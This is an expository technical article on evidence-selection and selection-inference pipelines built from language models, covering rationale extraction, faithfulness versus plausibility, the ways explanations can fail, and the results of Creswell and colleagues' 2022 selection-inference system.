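# Evidence-selection and selection-inference pipelines built from large language models

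## What evidence-selection pipelines are and where they came from

An evidence-selection pipeline answers questions about a text in two steps. One call to a language model picks out a few supporting sentences, and a separate call works out the answer from those sentences alone. Engineers build such pipelines for documents, health records and scientific papers. One attraction is that a reader can check the few selected sentences. Advocates also make the stronger claim that these sentences explain the answer, because the second call received nothing else from the text. Researchers first made this claim for small text classifiers, years before anyone built such pipelines from large language models.

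### Language models, calls and parametric knowledge

A language model is a neural network that developers train on a very large body of text to predict what comes next. Training sets the network's weights, the numbers (often billions of them) that determine its output. The user supplies a prompt, which may contain instructions, worked examples, documents and a question, and the model continues from there. Each run from prompt to output is a call. A call uses only the weights and the prompt, so a second call to the same model has no access to what the first one received unless the pipeline copies it into the new prompt. This is why a single model can perform two separate steps. Fine-tuning trains an existing model further on a smaller set of examples for a particular job. Unlike prompting, it changes the weights.

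Training on so much text leaves many facts in a model's weights. Augenstein (2026), in *Understanding the Interplay between LLMs' Utilisation of Parametric and Contextual Knowledge*, uses the common term for what a model learns this way, parametric knowledge. *That's Deprecated!* (2025), a study of code generation, defines it in a way anyone can apply, as whatever the model answers when given a question with no accompanying text.

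### A running example

The question is which river runs through Marie Curie's birthplace. The table gives five numbered sentences to answer it from, along with two altered versions. One version uses invented names throughout, so its question is about Ilsa Torvane's birthplace. The other changes a single word.

| | Original | Invented names | Danube version |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Marie Curie was born in Warsaw. | Ilsa Torvane was born in Quendry. | Marie Curie was born in Warsaw. |
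| 2 | Marie Curie moved to Paris in 1891. | Ilsa Torvane moved to Brask in 1891. | Marie Curie moved to Paris in 1891. |
| 3 | Paris lies on the Seine. | Brask lies on the Ommel. | Paris lies on the Seine. |
| 4 | Warsaw lies on the Vistula. | Quendry lies on the Tessarin. | Warsaw lies on the Danube. |
| 5 | Marie Curie won two Nobel Prizes. | Ilsa Torvane won two Brennick Medals. | Marie Curie won two Nobel Prizes. |

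The five sentences are the source text. The first prompt contains all five, the question, and a request for the numbers of the sentences needed to answer it. The model in this role is the selector, and a good one returns 1 and 4. Ordinary code then copies those two sentences, called the selection, into a new prompt with the question. The model call that receives this prompt is the answering step, and it replies "the Vistula". It does not receive sentences 2, 3 and 5, and this restriction is called the bottleneck. If the selector had returned 2 and 3 instead, an answering step that relied on the selection would have replied "the Seine", and a reader could have found the mistake by looking at the selection.

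With the original sentences, however, a correct answer reveals little about how the pipeline reached it, because nearly any large model can name the river in Warsaw without them. In the invented version, the right name has to come from the sentences, since no training text mentions Quendry or the Tessarin. In the Danube version, the sentences contradict what the model learned in training, so an answering step that follows its selection outputs "the Danube", and one that falls back on its weights outputs "the Vistula".

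Researchers call this last situation a knowledge conflict. *It's Not What You Say, It's How You Say It* (2026) gives the example of a prompt stating that the capital of France is London. Whether a model follows the prompt or its training depends on the model and the set-up. Augenstein notes that models often ignore context that conflicts with their training, while *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict* (2026) reports that four of five models followed a single contradicting passage at least 94 per cent of the time.

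Several systems from 2026 follow the two-step plan, though not always strictly. *PageRecall* (2026) describes a pipeline for answering questions about scientific papers. One full run takes 1,029 model calls, including 222 to locate evidence and 126 to write answers. *Toward Faithful and Complete Answer Construction from a Single Document* (Chen and Fleming, 2026) presents EVE, a system that divides the work into extraction, validation and enumeration. In health care, *Yale-DM-Lab at ArchEHR-QA 2026* (2026) includes a variant in which GPT-5.2 drafts an answer to a patient's question with citations to numbered sentences of the clinical record, then rewrites the answer from the cited sentences only. The bottleneck is looser than in the Curie example because the drafting call receives the whole clinical note and the rewriting call receives the draft, so information from the note can reach the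 final answer without being in the cited sentences.

### Training a selector and a predictor together

The design comes from a problem with the neural networks of the mid-2010s, which could predict a rating from a product review quite accurately, but nobody could tell which part of the review the prediction rested on. Lei, Barzilay and Jaakkola (2016), in *Rationalizing Neural Predictions*, split the network into a selector, which marks each word of the review as kept or dropped, and a predictor, which estimates the rating from the kept words. They called the kept words a rationale and required it to be short and coherent. It also had to be sufficient, meaning that the predictor should reach nearly the same rating from the rationale as from the full review. In their opening example, a review gives a beer five stars for its look, and the rationale is the phrase "a very pleasant ruby red-amber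 color".

Nobody told the selector which words to keep. Lei and colleagues trained both parts at once, from the ratings alone, to minimise one cost:

$$\text{cost}(z,x,y) = \lVert \text{enc}(z,x) - y \rVert^2 + \lambda_1 \lVert z \rVert + \lambda_2 \sum_t |z_t - z_{t-1}|$$

Here x is the review, y the true rating, z the string of ones and zeros that marks the kept words, and enc(z, x) the predictor's estimate. The first term is the predictor's error from the kept words alone. The λ₁ term penalizes each word kept, and the λ₂ term penalizes each switch between keeping and dropping, which favours whole phrases over scattered words. A review has too many possible selections to sum over them all, so training samples a few and raises the probability of those for which these terms have a low total, a technique from reinforcement learning.

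They tested the selector on 994 beer reviews whose sentences annotators had labelled by aspect. Of the words selected for appearance, 96 per cent lay in sentences about appearance. The figures for smell and palate were 95 and 80 per cent. A baseline that ranked words by the network's attention weights (numbers that set how much each word contributes to the network's summary of the text) reached 81, 88 and 65 per cent. The selector kept 7 to 14 per cent of the text and had at most 358,000 parameters, which is tiny by present standards.

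### FRESH: training the parts separately

Joint training was fragile. When Jain, Pinter and colleagues reran the method on single sentences from film reviews in *Learning to Faithfully Rationalize by Construction* (2020), one variant scored between 0.49 and 0.83 depending on the random seed. The selector also tended to keep either the entire text or none of it. Their alternative, FRESH (Faithful Rationale Extraction from Saliency tHresholding), trains the parts one after another.

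1. A support model learns to predict the label from the full text. Its predictions go unused. Its only purpose is to give each word an importance score, which FRESH takes from the model's attention weights or from gradients (how strongly the output reacts to small changes in a word's representation).
2. An extractor turns the scores into a selection. It keeps either the k highest-scoring words or the unbroken stretch of k words with the highest total, where k is 10 to 30 per cent of the text. It can apply this rule directly or be a model trained to imitate it.
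3. A new predictor learns to predict the label from the extracted snippets, and both in training and in testing it receives nothing else from the document.

All of the models start from BERT, a language model Google released in 2018, or one of its variants. Jain and colleagues called the outcome "faithful by construction" because the snippet was the only text the predictor received. This guarantee covers only the predictor, so it holds even if the importance scores badly misrepresent the support model. In tasks that include a question, the predictor receives the full question, and the extractor shortens only the passage.

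The restriction reduced accuracy less than one might expect. The next table lists the macro F1 score of each method's best variant. Macro F1 ranges from 0 to 1 and gives every class equal weight.

| Task | Text kept | Full text | FRESH | Joint training (Lei and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment of single sentences | 20% | 0.90 | 0.81 | 0.74 |
| Topic of news articles | 20% | 0.94 | 0.91 | 0.92 |
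| Findings of clinical trials | 10% | 0.73 | 0.68 | 0.53 |
| Sentiment of film reviews | 30% | 0.95 | 0.94 | 0.87 |
| Whether an answer about a passage is true | 20% | 0.68 | 0.67 | 0.64 |

Li, He and colleagues (2023) still used this recipe in *Towards Faithful Explanations for Text Classification*. They trained predictors on extracted text and got results comparable to those of a model given the full text.

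Jain and colleagues also ran a study in which people took the predictor's place. They drew 100 test items from each of two tasks, the film reviews and the true-or-false answers, and showed every extract to three paid annotators. Some extracts came from FRESH or the jointly trained model, and others were passages people had marked as evidence or words picked at random. The annotators gave the label, rated their confidence from 1 to 4, and rated how easy the extract was to read from 1 to 5. For the true-or-false task, the instructions were to use only the passage in front of them, even if they had seen a similar one before.

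On the film reviews, annotators chose the right label for 92 per cent of items when shown unbroken FRESH extracts, and for 99 per cent when shown the human-marked evidence. They were also right for 84 per cent when shown random stretches of the same length, so the verdict must be clear from much of any review. On the true-or-false task, they were right for 69 per cent with FRESH extracts, 65 per cent with random stretches and 87 per cent with human-marked evidence. The four-point difference between FRESH and random stretches is too small to distinguish FRESH from chance selection on that task. Annotators clearly preferred unbroken text to scattered words. Jain and colleagues concluded that the extracts were "reasonably plausible", which is a more modest claim than calling them "faithful".

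### Faithfulness and plausibility

The difference between plausibility and faithfulness matters for claims about these pipelines. In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) define plausibility as how convincing an explanation is to people, and faithfulness as how accurately it reflects the process that produced the output. An explanation can have either property without the other. Jacovi and Goldberg worry most about a judge who sees a prediction of whether a defendant will reoffend, with a convincing explanation that has little to do with how the model made the prediction.

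People cannot tell by inspection whether an explanation is faithful. As Jacovi and Goldberg point out, anyone who understood the model well enough to judge this would not need the explanation. Measuring whether users make better decisions does not help either. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random content words when its answer is right and random punctuation when it is wrong. Users would soon learn to trust the nicer-looking highlights and would make better decisions, even though the highlights do not describe how the system works.

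By this standard, the FRESH user study and the beer-review test, which scored selections against human labels, both measured plausibility. Neither could show that the selections were faithful. Plausibility and faithfulness may still tend to occur together. *Towards Faithful Natural Language Explanations* (2024) found a positive correlation between faithfulness scores and plausibility as rated by GPT-4o, though on a small sample. Such a correlation is little help in judging whether the explanation for a single answer is faithful. Sentences 1 and 4 are a plausible explanation of "the Vistula", but they would look the same if the answering step had not used them.

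The case for faithfulness in FRESH therefore rests on how it is built. In 2020, the accepted standard was that a selection was faithful if it was provably the predictor's only input. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) record this standard in *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* and describe selections that meet it but explain nothing useful. They say any claim that a design is inherently interpretable should be verified before it is trusted. Jain and colleagues conceded part of the point. Their guarantee covers which words the predictor received, but not why the extractor chose those words or how the predictor used them.

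### What changed with large pretrained models

*Selection-Inference* (Creswell, Shanahan and Higgins, 2022) gave both jobs to pretrained language models. Its 7-billion-parameter model, roughly 20,000 times the size of the beer-review selector, needed five worked examples in the prompt and no fine-tuning. This removed the need for joint training, which had caused so much trouble in the older method. Developers could still fine-tune, as *Faithful Reasoning Using Large Language Models* (2022) soon did, but they could now build a working pipeline by writing two prompts.

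The parts also became far more capable. A FRESH predictor could only return one of a few labels, but a large model can take "Marie Curie was born in Warsaw" and "Warsaw lies on the Vistula" and write a new sentence that follows from both. Later steps can build on that sentence, so the design could now be used for questions that need several steps of reasoning.

The same models also have knowledge from training. FRESH's predictor had some too, since BERT learned from general text, but it could not reveal what rating a stranger had given a beer in a review the network had never received. The answer to the Curie question, however, is already in the weights. Jain and colleagues could ask their annotators to disregard passages they remembered, and a developer can put a similar instruction in a prompt, but the bottleneck does not enforce it. An answering step that replies "the Vistula" when it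 receives sentences 1 and 4 may well give the same reply when it receives sentences 2 and 3, or no sentences at all.

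## The argument that such a pipeline is faithful, premise by premise

If the answering step in the Curie example gives the same reply with or without sentences 1 and 4, then those sentences do not explain the reply, even if the code strictly withholds the other three. The argument for faithfulness therefore needs more than the bottleneck, and it has five premises.

1. The answering step receives nothing from the source text except the selection.
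2. The selector copies the selection from the source text and does not invent it.
3. The rest of the source text therefore cannot affect the answer except through the selection.
4. The answer depends on what the selected words say.
5. The selector picked those words as evidence and did not settle the answer itself.

Published versions of the argument tend to go straight from premise 1 to premise 4. *Rationalizing Transformer Predictions via End-To-End Differentiable Self-Training* (2025) says that the classifier in the older design uses only the selected words, and concludes that this ensures they "were responsible for the classification". But a classifier that outputs "positive" for every input also uses only the selected words, even though they have no effect on its output. *Faithful Reasoning Using Large Language Models* makes the stronger claim that its final step cannot rely on knowledge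 in the weights, because the prompt contains little beyond the last inference and the answer options. A sparse prompt gives the model fewer cues for recalling an answer, but the final step still runs on the same weights.

### Information flow and reasoning

Premises 1 to 3 imply information-flow faithfulness, the property that the source text can affect the answer only through the selection. A programmer can check most of this by reading the code that builds the second prompt. Premises 4 and 5 concern what happens inside the two calls, which the code doesn't show. They are needed for reasoning faithfulness, the property that each step computes its output in the way its visible text suggests. In the Curie example, this would mean the selector found sentences 1 and 4 relevant and the answering step combined them.

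A reader might assume that a highlighted passage was enough to make the decision, that it contains all the information behind the decision, or that the selector chose it before the outcome was decided. Jacovi and Goldberg list these assumptions and argue that the two-step design guarantees none of them, particularly when both parts have learned the task in training.

Chen and Fleming, whose EVE system extracts before it answers, use "faithfulness" in yet another sense, to mean avoiding content that the document does not support. By that standard, "the Vistula" is faithful to the original Curie sentences even if the model produced it from memory.

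### What the bottleneck guarantees

Let x be the source text, q the question, z the selection and y the answer. The selector s and the answering step p are then two functions:

$$z = s(x, q), \qquad y = p(z, q)$$

The source text x does not appear in the second function. Language models usually sample their output at random, so p fixes the probability of each answer and not a single answer, but those probabilities depend only on z and q. Once someone knows the selection and the question, the source text provides no further information about the answer:

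$$y \perp x \mid z, q$$

The symbol ⊥ means "is independent of", and the bar means "given". The Curie pipeline shows why this holds. If a developer rewrites sentences 2, 3 and 5 and the selector still returns 1 and 4, the second prompt stays exactly the same, and so does the probability of each answer.

*Faithfulness as Information Flow* (Jia, Benton and Easley, 2026) studies models that write out their reasoning and then answer in the same call, with the prompt still available throughout. Jia and colleagues want the reasoning to screen off the prompt, so that the prompt adds almost nothing about the answer once the reasoning is known. A single call does not guarantee this, so they estimate how far it falls short by blocking the answer's access to the prompt and measuring how the answer probabilities shift. Two separate calls meet the condition exactly for the source text, but the question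 still reaches the answering step directly unless the developer withholds it, as Creswell and colleagues did.

The independence has a consequence known as the data-processing inequality. Mutual information, written I, measures in bits how much knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another. For the pipeline,

$$I(x; y \mid q) \le I(x; z \mid q)$$

The answer cannot contain more information about the source text than the selection did. If the selector leaves out a fact and nothing in the selection hints at it, the answering step cannot recover it from the selection. This bound follows because the selection and the answer together contain I(x; z | q) + I(x; y | z, q) bits about the source text, and the answer alone cannot contain more than the pair. The second term is zero because the answer is independent of the source text given the selection and the question.

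*Enhancing the Rationale-Input Alignment for Self-explaining Rationalization* (2023) points out that uncertainty about the correct label is never greater given the full text than given a selection from it. An ideal predictor would therefore lose nothing by reading everything. Real predictors make errors, however, and Creswell and colleagues found that their models did worse when irrelevant facts accompanied the relevant ones. A pipeline can therefore sometimes beat a single call that receives the whole document.

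The independence does not require premise 2, because a selector that made up its own sentences would still be the only route from the source text to the answer. Copying matters because it prevents the selector from passing on sentences that are not in the source text. If the source text is the Danube version and the selector can write freely, it could pass on "Warsaw lies on the Vistula", and the answering step could follow this sentence perfectly and still contradict the document. The selector could also just write the answer. Creswell and colleagues found that a selector that wrote freely often made up facts, so they had the model score the existing facts instead.

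Premise 3 also does not prevent unselected sentences from affecting the answer. They cannot reach the answering step, but they can change which sentences do. *Have We Learned to Explain?* (Jethani, Sudarshan and colleagues, 2021) gives a medical example. In a patient with chest pain, the blood level of troponin, a marker of heart injury, indicates which image to use. If the level is abnormal, imaging of the heart is the better guide to the risk of death. If it is normal, a chest X-ray may be. A selector can read the troponin level, pass on the appropriate image and leave the level out. Jethani and colleagues prove that when a selector and predictor are trained together with a penalty for each input selected, the best solution leaves out inputs that, like troponin, determine which others to select. The troponin level would then affect every prediction but appear in no explanation, without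 any breach of the bottleneck.

### Facts that shaped both the text and the weights

The equations above treat the weights of both models as fixed. With large pretrained models, it matters where those weights came from. The causal graph has four groups of arrows:

- facts about the world → source text
- facts about the world → training text → weights
- source text, question and weights → selection
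- selection, question and weights → answer

There is no arrow from the source text to the answer, as premise 3 requires, but a path that avoids the selection still connects them, because facts about the world are a common cause of both. The facts influence the source text, and they influence the answer through the training text and the weights. For example, Warsaw lies on the Vistula, so that fact appears in sentence 4 and also in many training documents, which led the model to output "the Vistula". The sentence and the answer can therefore agree even though neither influenced the other.

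*Can Prompt Probe Pretrained Language Models?* (2022) includes pretraining in a causal graph in much the same way, but it studies how to test which facts a model has stored. It finds three "backdoor paths", which link two things without one affecting the other. Because of these paths, a model's score on such a test does not measure the model's own causal contribution to that score.

The same problem affects anyone who judges a pipeline by how often its answers match its documents. Suppose a developer runs it on a thousand ordinary documents and finds that nearly every answer matches. Each match could have come through the selection or through the weights. The result can even appear to break the data-processing inequality. A selector that always passes on an empty string conveys zero bits about the source text, yet the answer to the Curie question would still match sentence 4 nearly every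 time. The inequality survives because it holds for a fixed question and fixed weights, and the match comes from the facts that shaped both the document and the weights. With θ standing for the weights, the full independence statement is

$$y \perp x \mid z, q, \theta$$

A developer can test whether the answer depends on the source text by editing that text at run time. Suppose the developer replaces "Vistula" with "Danube" in sentence 4, so that the sentence no longer depends on the facts about the world. If the answer becomes "the Danube", the change must have come through the selection, because training is over and the edit cannot alter the weights. (With random sampling, the developer would need to repeat both runs to be sure that the edit made the difference.) If the answer stays "the Vistula", the edited fact had no influence on it. Observing that the answer agreed with the text in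 the original run would not have revealed this.

The developer has to make the edit, because a published text may already be in the training data. An alternate-history novel that puts Warsaw on the Danube, for example, would be a weaker test, since the model could have learned "the Danube" from the novel during training. The version with invented names also prevents the model from answering from its weights, because they contain nothing about Quendry.

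### Whether the answer depends on the selection

This problem affects premise 4 most, because models do not always follow a text that contradicts their training. Jia and colleagues explain why the bottleneck cannot establish that the selection influenced the answer. They want written reasoning to contain enough to determine the answer, to screen off the prompt, and to have a causal effect on the answer. None of these properties follows from the others. Establishing the causal effect requires changing the reasoning and observing the answer, so reading transcripts is not enough. Likewise, a selection may contain everything needed for the answer, and be all that the answering step received from the document, without having influenced the answer.

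Measuring this influence is difficult. Jia and colleagues compared two models on questions where a planted hint had changed the answer. The reasoning of Qwen3-8B acknowledged the hint in 89.4 per cent of these cases and that of DeepSeek-R1-Distill-14B in 54.3 per cent, so they expected the Qwen model to depend more on its written reasoning. But when they hid the reasoning and measured how far the answer probabilities moved, they found a larger shift in the DeepSeek model. A measure based on gradients ranked the two as expected, but it requires access to the weights, which users of most commercial models do not have. Because the comparison covers only two models, it gives some reason to doubt the measure based on hiding the reasoning but little evidence that the gradient measure is reliable.

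Fu, Bao and colleagues (2025), in *Correlation or Causation*, used interventions to sort models by causal structure. They replaced a model's written reasoning with random reasoning, and in a separate test added a misleading suggestion to the instruction. If accuracy fell only in the first test, they classed the case as a causal chain, in which the instruction shapes the reasoning and the reasoning determines the answer. Ordinary language models fitted this pattern in 9 of 30 combinations of model and task, and models trained to reason at length in 19 of 30. In 8 of the 30 combinations for ordinary models, neither change had a significant effect, which Fu and colleagues compare to reciting a memorised answer. (They also have a "common cause" class, but there the common cause is the instruction in the prompt, not facts met in training.)

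The same model could depend on its reasoning in one task and not in another. GPT-4, a model from 2023, solved 94.6 per cent of a set of mathematical word problems with its own reasoning and 93.2 per cent with random reasoning in its place. On three-digit multiplication, this substitution cut its accuracy from 81.6 to 4.0 per cent. The division of tasks into those with an effect and those without is rough, because it relies on statistical significance, which depends partly on the number of questions. A relative fall of 7.1 per cent counted as no effect in a task with 204 questions, while one of 8.3 per cent counted as an effect in a task with 600.

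Developers can also secure premise 4 by not using a language model for the answering step. *Lie to Me* (2026) describes an earlier system, Faithful CoT, in which a language model translates the question into a program, and running the program produces the answer. An ordinary program interpreter has no stored facts about Warsaw that it could use instead. However, *Lie to Me* points out that much open-ended reasoning cannot be translated into symbols. This design also does not secure premise 5, because the translating model could work out the answer itself and write a program that merely prints it.

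### How much the choice alone can carry

According to premise 4, the answer depends on what the selected words say. It could instead depend on which words the selector chose. Suppose the source text has 20 sentences and the selector must pick two. The number of possible selections is

$$\binom{20}{2} = \frac{20 \times 19}{2} = 190, \qquad \log_2 190 \approx 7.6 \text{ bits}$$

Identifying one of four answer options takes only log₂ 4 = 2 bits. If the selector and the answering step shared a code, a different set of 47 sentence pairs could stand for each option, with two of the 190 possible pairs left over. The answering step could then return the selector's choice of option without using any sentence as evidence. Limiting the selection to one sentence would not prevent this, because a choice among 20 sentences still carries about 4.3 bits.

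These figures are upper limits. To use all 7.6 bits, the answering step must identify which two of the 20 sentences it has received. It can do this if the program keeps the sentence numbers or leaves gaps where it removed text. Copying only the sentences into a new prompt hides their positions, although their length, order or wording could still serve as a signal. The two steps also need a shared code. Models that train together can develop one, while models that are trained separately or only prompted have less opportunity to do so.

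Such codes do arise in joint training. Jethani and colleagues trained a selector and predictor together on images of handwritten digits, letting the selector pass on only one pixel per image. The predictor named the digit correctly 96 per cent of the time. One pixel's brightness cannot distinguish ten digits, but each image has 784 pixels, so the choice of pixel can carry 9.6 bits, and naming a digit takes only 3.3. *Understanding Interlocking Dynamics of Cooperative Rationalization* (2021) describes the usual training goal, which is to make the selection as informative as possible about the label. That goal equally rewards information carried by the words and by the choice of which words to select.

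*Explanations That Reveal All Through the Definition of Encoding* (Puli, Nguyen and Ranganath, 2024) mathematically defines "encoding", in which a selection hides a prediction in the choice of inputs. The paper reports that explanations generated by a large language model also encoded predictions, so the problem is not limited to small networks trained as a pair.

### What the selector does before it selects

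Zheng, Booth and colleagues (2021), in *The Irrationality of Neural Rationale Models*, accept that the bottleneck makes the selection a cause of the prediction, but deny that this makes the prediction understandable. In their view, the selector should be an "unbiased evidence collector" that gathers everything relevant and leaves the decision to the next step, and nobody can confirm that it does this without understanding how it selects. They compare the selection to the compact summary of an image that the last layer of an image classifier receives as its only input. People do not treat that summary as an explanation, because the layers that produced it are opaque, and a selection looks more like an explanation mainly because it consists of words.

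To see how well people understand real selectors, Zheng and colleagues trained two small sentiment models and replaced single words in film-review sentences with close synonyms. Even when the prediction stayed the same, the selection changed in 23 per cent of cases for one model and 34 per cent for the other. Graduate students who knew machine learning then saw ten examples of a model's selections and tried to match further selections to the original and altered sentences. They got 45 of 80 right, about what they would have got by guessing. People who saw the selectors' output therefore could not tell what the selectors were doing, but this does not show that the selectors had already determined the predictions.

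Jacovi and Goldberg thought that a selector could be neutral if it had no access to the task. A question-answering pipeline cannot meet that condition, because the selector needs the question to judge which sentences are relevant. When a question takes several steps, the selector must also do some of the reasoning. To choose "Warsaw lies on the Vistula" over "Paris lies on the Seine", it must already have worked out that Curie was born in Warsaw, which nearly answers the question. Premise 5 can therefore hold only to a degree, and the reader does not see the selector's reasoning. Jacovi and Goldberg would give up the premise, answer from the full text first, and then openly present the selection as support for a decision already made. Zheng and colleagues want the selection to come first.

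### Which premise each objection attacks

The main objections to these pipelines deny different premises. The table illustrates each with the Curie question.

| Objection | In the Curie pipeline | Premises denied |
|---|---|---|
| Leak around the bottleneck | The answering step also receives a draft based on all five sentences. | 1 and 3 |
| Invented evidence | The document says "Danube", but the selector passes on a sentence with "Vistula". | 2 |
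| Parametric bypass | The answering step replies "the Vistula" after receiving sentences 2 and 3. | 4 |
| Reasoning that does not match its text | The visible steps combine sentences 1 and 4, but changing those steps leaves the answer as it was. | 4 |
| Hidden signal | The choice of sentences stands for an answer, whatever the sentences say. | 4 and 5 |
| Dominant selector | The selector settles on "the Seine" and passes on only sentences 2 and 3. | 5 |
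| Post-rationalization | A single call receives all five sentences, answers from memory and then cites sentence 4. | 1, 3 and 4 |

A test that catches one of these failures can miss another. If a developer edits a selected sentence and the answer changes to match, that is good evidence against parametric bypass. But a pipeline with a dominant selector would pass the same test, because its answering step does follow the sentences it receives. To detect a dominant selector, the developer would have to find out what caused the selector to choose those sentences.

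## Selection-inference with a prompted language model

The selection-inference system that Creswell and colleagues at DeepMind published in May 2022 differs from the Curie pipeline in two ways. Its answering step does not receive the question, and the two calls can alternate for several rounds, with each new conclusion added to the text that later rounds use.

Creswell and colleagues designed it after testing language models on dozens of logic tasks. The models usually managed a single step of inference but did badly when a problem needed several. Irrelevant text hurt them too. On 2WikiMultiHop, whose questions combine several facts from Wikipedia, they averaged 13.6 per cent with no text at all, 1.5 per cent with whole paragraphs, and 35.6 per cent with only the relevant facts. (Those facts came as short database entries, so the format may explain part of the gain.)

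### The loop

The system keeps a list of statements, the context, which at the start is just the source text. Each round has four steps.

1. The selector receives the context, the question and five worked examples, and picks a few statements from the context.
2. Code joins these statements into an unfinished argument of the form "A. We know that B. Therefore," and sends it to the answering step after some finished examples of the same form.
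3. The answering step continues the text, and code keeps the first sentence as a new fact.
4. Code adds the new fact to the context.

With C for the context, q for the question, s for the selection, f for the new fact and t for the round, this is

$$s_t = \text{select}(C_t, q), \qquad f_t = \text{infer}(s_t), \qquad C_{t+1} = C_t \cup \{f_t\}$$

After a fixed number of rounds, the last new fact serves as the answer. The same 7-billion-parameter model from DeepMind's Gopher family does both selection and inference.

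The system had no way to detect when it had reached an answer, so Creswell and colleagues set the number of rounds by hand. They used two sets of artificial problems. bAbI consists of toy stories about people, animals and objects, and most of its tasks ran for a single round. In ProofWriter, the task is to decide whether a statement is true, given facts and rules about invented characters. Its problems ran for as many rounds as the shortest solution needed, a number that a user with a new question would not know.

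### Scoring statements instead of writing them

Creswell and colleagues show how a model can make up facts when it writes freely. Their example uses chain of thought, a rival method in which the model writes its reasoning and its answer in one call. In one bAbI text, Greg and Julius are frogs, Greg is white, and Brian is a green rhino. Asked what colour Julius is, the model wrote that Brian is a frog and that Brian is green, and concluded that Julius is green. The argument reads well even though its first premise contradicts the text.

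The repair was to stop the selector from writing. For each statement c already in the context, the system computes how probable the model finds it as the next part of the selection, and keeps the statement with the highest total:

$$c^{*} = \arg\max_{c \in C_t} \sum_i \log p(c_i \mid \text{examples}, C_t, q, s, c_{<i})$$

Here the cᵢ are the tokens of the statement (words or pieces of words), c with the subscript <i means the tokens before the i-th, and s is what the system has selected so far in this round. The sum is the statement's log-likelihood. The system appends the highest-scoring statement to the selection, then scores the statements again to find the next one. Since each token adds a negative number to the sum, the rule tends to penalize long statements. For ProofWriter, where some rules need one fact and others need two, the options included the word "Therefore", and choosing it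 ended the selection.

This kind of selector can still choose a useless statement, even though it cannot invent one. Two of the paper's authors, who could see the correct answers, checked 50 problems from each of five bAbI tasks. The table shows the percentage of cases that passed each check for chain of thought (CoT) and selection-inference (SI).

| bAbI task | Selection is in the text: CoT | SI | Selection is valid: CoT | SI | Inference is correct: CoT | SI |
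|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (one supporting fact) | 82 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 52 | 96 |
| 2 (two supporting facts) | 68 | 100 | 12 | 24 | 16 | 24 |
| 3 (three supporting facts) | 6 | 100 | 4 | 12 | 2 | 2 |
| 15 (deduction) | 62 | 100 | 68 | 100 | 68 | 100 |
| 16 (induction) | 42 | 100 | 52 | 62 | 52 | 58 |

Scoring fixed the invented facts completely. On tasks 2 and 3, however, most of the real facts it selected were the wrong ones.

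### Why the answering step does not get the question

Suppose the selector in the Curie example wrongly picks sentences 2 and 3. The answering step would then receive "Marie Curie moved to Paris in 1891. We know that Paris lies on the Seine. Therefore,". This prompt doesn't mention a birthplace, so the model is unlikely to output "the Vistula". It might well do so if the prompt also contained the question.

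Even when the question is withheld, the model can partly infer it from the worked examples, which show what kind of conclusion to draw. In bAbI task 2, the examples end with sentences such as "the apple is in the bedroom". If the selection then mentions a football and a trip to the bathroom, the model can work out that it should state where the football is. Without this cue, its conclusions would hardly be useful. The selection also hints at the question, since the selector was given the question when choosing it.

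### Greg the lion, in two rounds

Task 16 of bAbI requires induction, inferring a general rule from particular cases. In the paper's main example, the question is what colour Greg is. The text includes the facts that Greg is a lion, Brian is a lion and Brian is white, along with descriptions of other animals.

| Round | New in the context | Selection | New fact |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Nothing yet | Brian is a lion. Brian is white. | Lions are often white. |
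| 2 | Lions are often white. | Lions are often white. Greg is a lion. | Greg is white. |

In round 1, the answering step generalises from Brian without any indication that the question is about Greg. One white lion does not prove that lions are white, but there is no better evidence in the text, and the guess counts as correct in this task. Round 2 is ordinary deduction from the new rule. A reader can see that the whole answer depends on Brian, and could replace the rule with a better one and run round 2 again.

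In round 1 of another trace for the same question, the selector picked a grey swan called Julius, and the answering step wrote that swans are often grey. In round 2, the system produced the rule about lions, then stopped without stating Greg's colour. Creswell and colleagues present this as recovery from an error. They take the last word of the last new fact as the answer, which here is "white", so they count the trace as fully correct even though its argument is unfinished.

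### The 2022 results

The main comparison covered ten tasks: the five from bAbI and five levels of ProofWriter that need between zero and five reasoning steps. Each method had five worked examples. In the "plain" condition, the model answered without written reasoning. These are the average accuracies, in per cent, from the May 2022 version.

| Method | Model size | Generative scoring | Multiple-choice scoring |
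|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 7 billion | 2.94 | 57.31 |
| Chain of thought | 7 billion | 41.32 | – |
| Selection-inference | 7 billion | 58.75 | – |
| Plain | 280 billion | 31.19 | 51.45 |
| Chain of thought | 280 billion | 44.03 | – |

Under generative scoring, the model writes an answer, which must match the correct one exactly apart from capitalization and punctuation. Under multiple-choice scoring, the tester computes the probability the model assigns to each listed option and counts the most probable one as the model's answer.

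The choice matters a great deal here. The same 7-billion-parameter model, without selection-inference, rises from 2.94 to 57.31 per cent when the scoring changes, which leaves selection-inference only 1.4 points ahead. In the version that Creswell and colleagues published at a 2023 conference, the plain multiple-choice figure is 59.21 per cent, slightly above the 58.75 for selection-inference, although the text still describes it as significantly worse. (That version also raises the larger model's plain generative score from 31.19 to 33.84 per cent.)

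The ProofWriter scores show why the generative baseline is so low. Every statement in ProofWriter is either true or false, so guessing should be right about half the time if the two are equally common. The plain 7-billion-parameter model scored 0.34 per cent, which must largely reflect answers in the wrong form. Creswell and colleagues scored selection-inference differently on these tasks, counting its answer as "true" if one of its new facts matched the statement and as "false" otherwise. Selection-inference scored 57.93 per cent, but a system that derived nothing useful would still get about half the answers right under this rule.

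Chain of thought with the same small model scored 15.73 per cent on ProofWriter. If all ten tasks carry equal weight, the published averages imply that it scored about 67 per cent on the bAbI tasks, against about 60 for selection-inference. Selection-inference's overall lead over chain of thought would then come entirely from ProofWriter. Still, selection-inference was the only method to answer every question in the bAbI deduction task correctly, and it beat all the others on the two easiest levels of ProofWriter. Its lead shrank as problems needed more steps.

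Fine-tuning both parts on single reasoning steps raised the ProofWriter score from 57.93 to 78.95 per cent. The answering step passed 99 per cent accuracy after 300 training updates. The selector was still the weaker part after 40,000 updates, especially on the first selections of long problems, where it has to plan ahead. Creswell and colleagues likewise observed that most failures in the prompted system began with a bad selection.

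### What "causal" covers

Creswell and colleagues call the traces causal, meaning that each step follows from the one before and depends on it. They write that the model "cannot bypass the selection to compute its answer". They base this claim on the design, which does establish premises 1 to 3. The second prompt contains only the selection and some fixed examples, and scoring ensures that the selector copies from the context.

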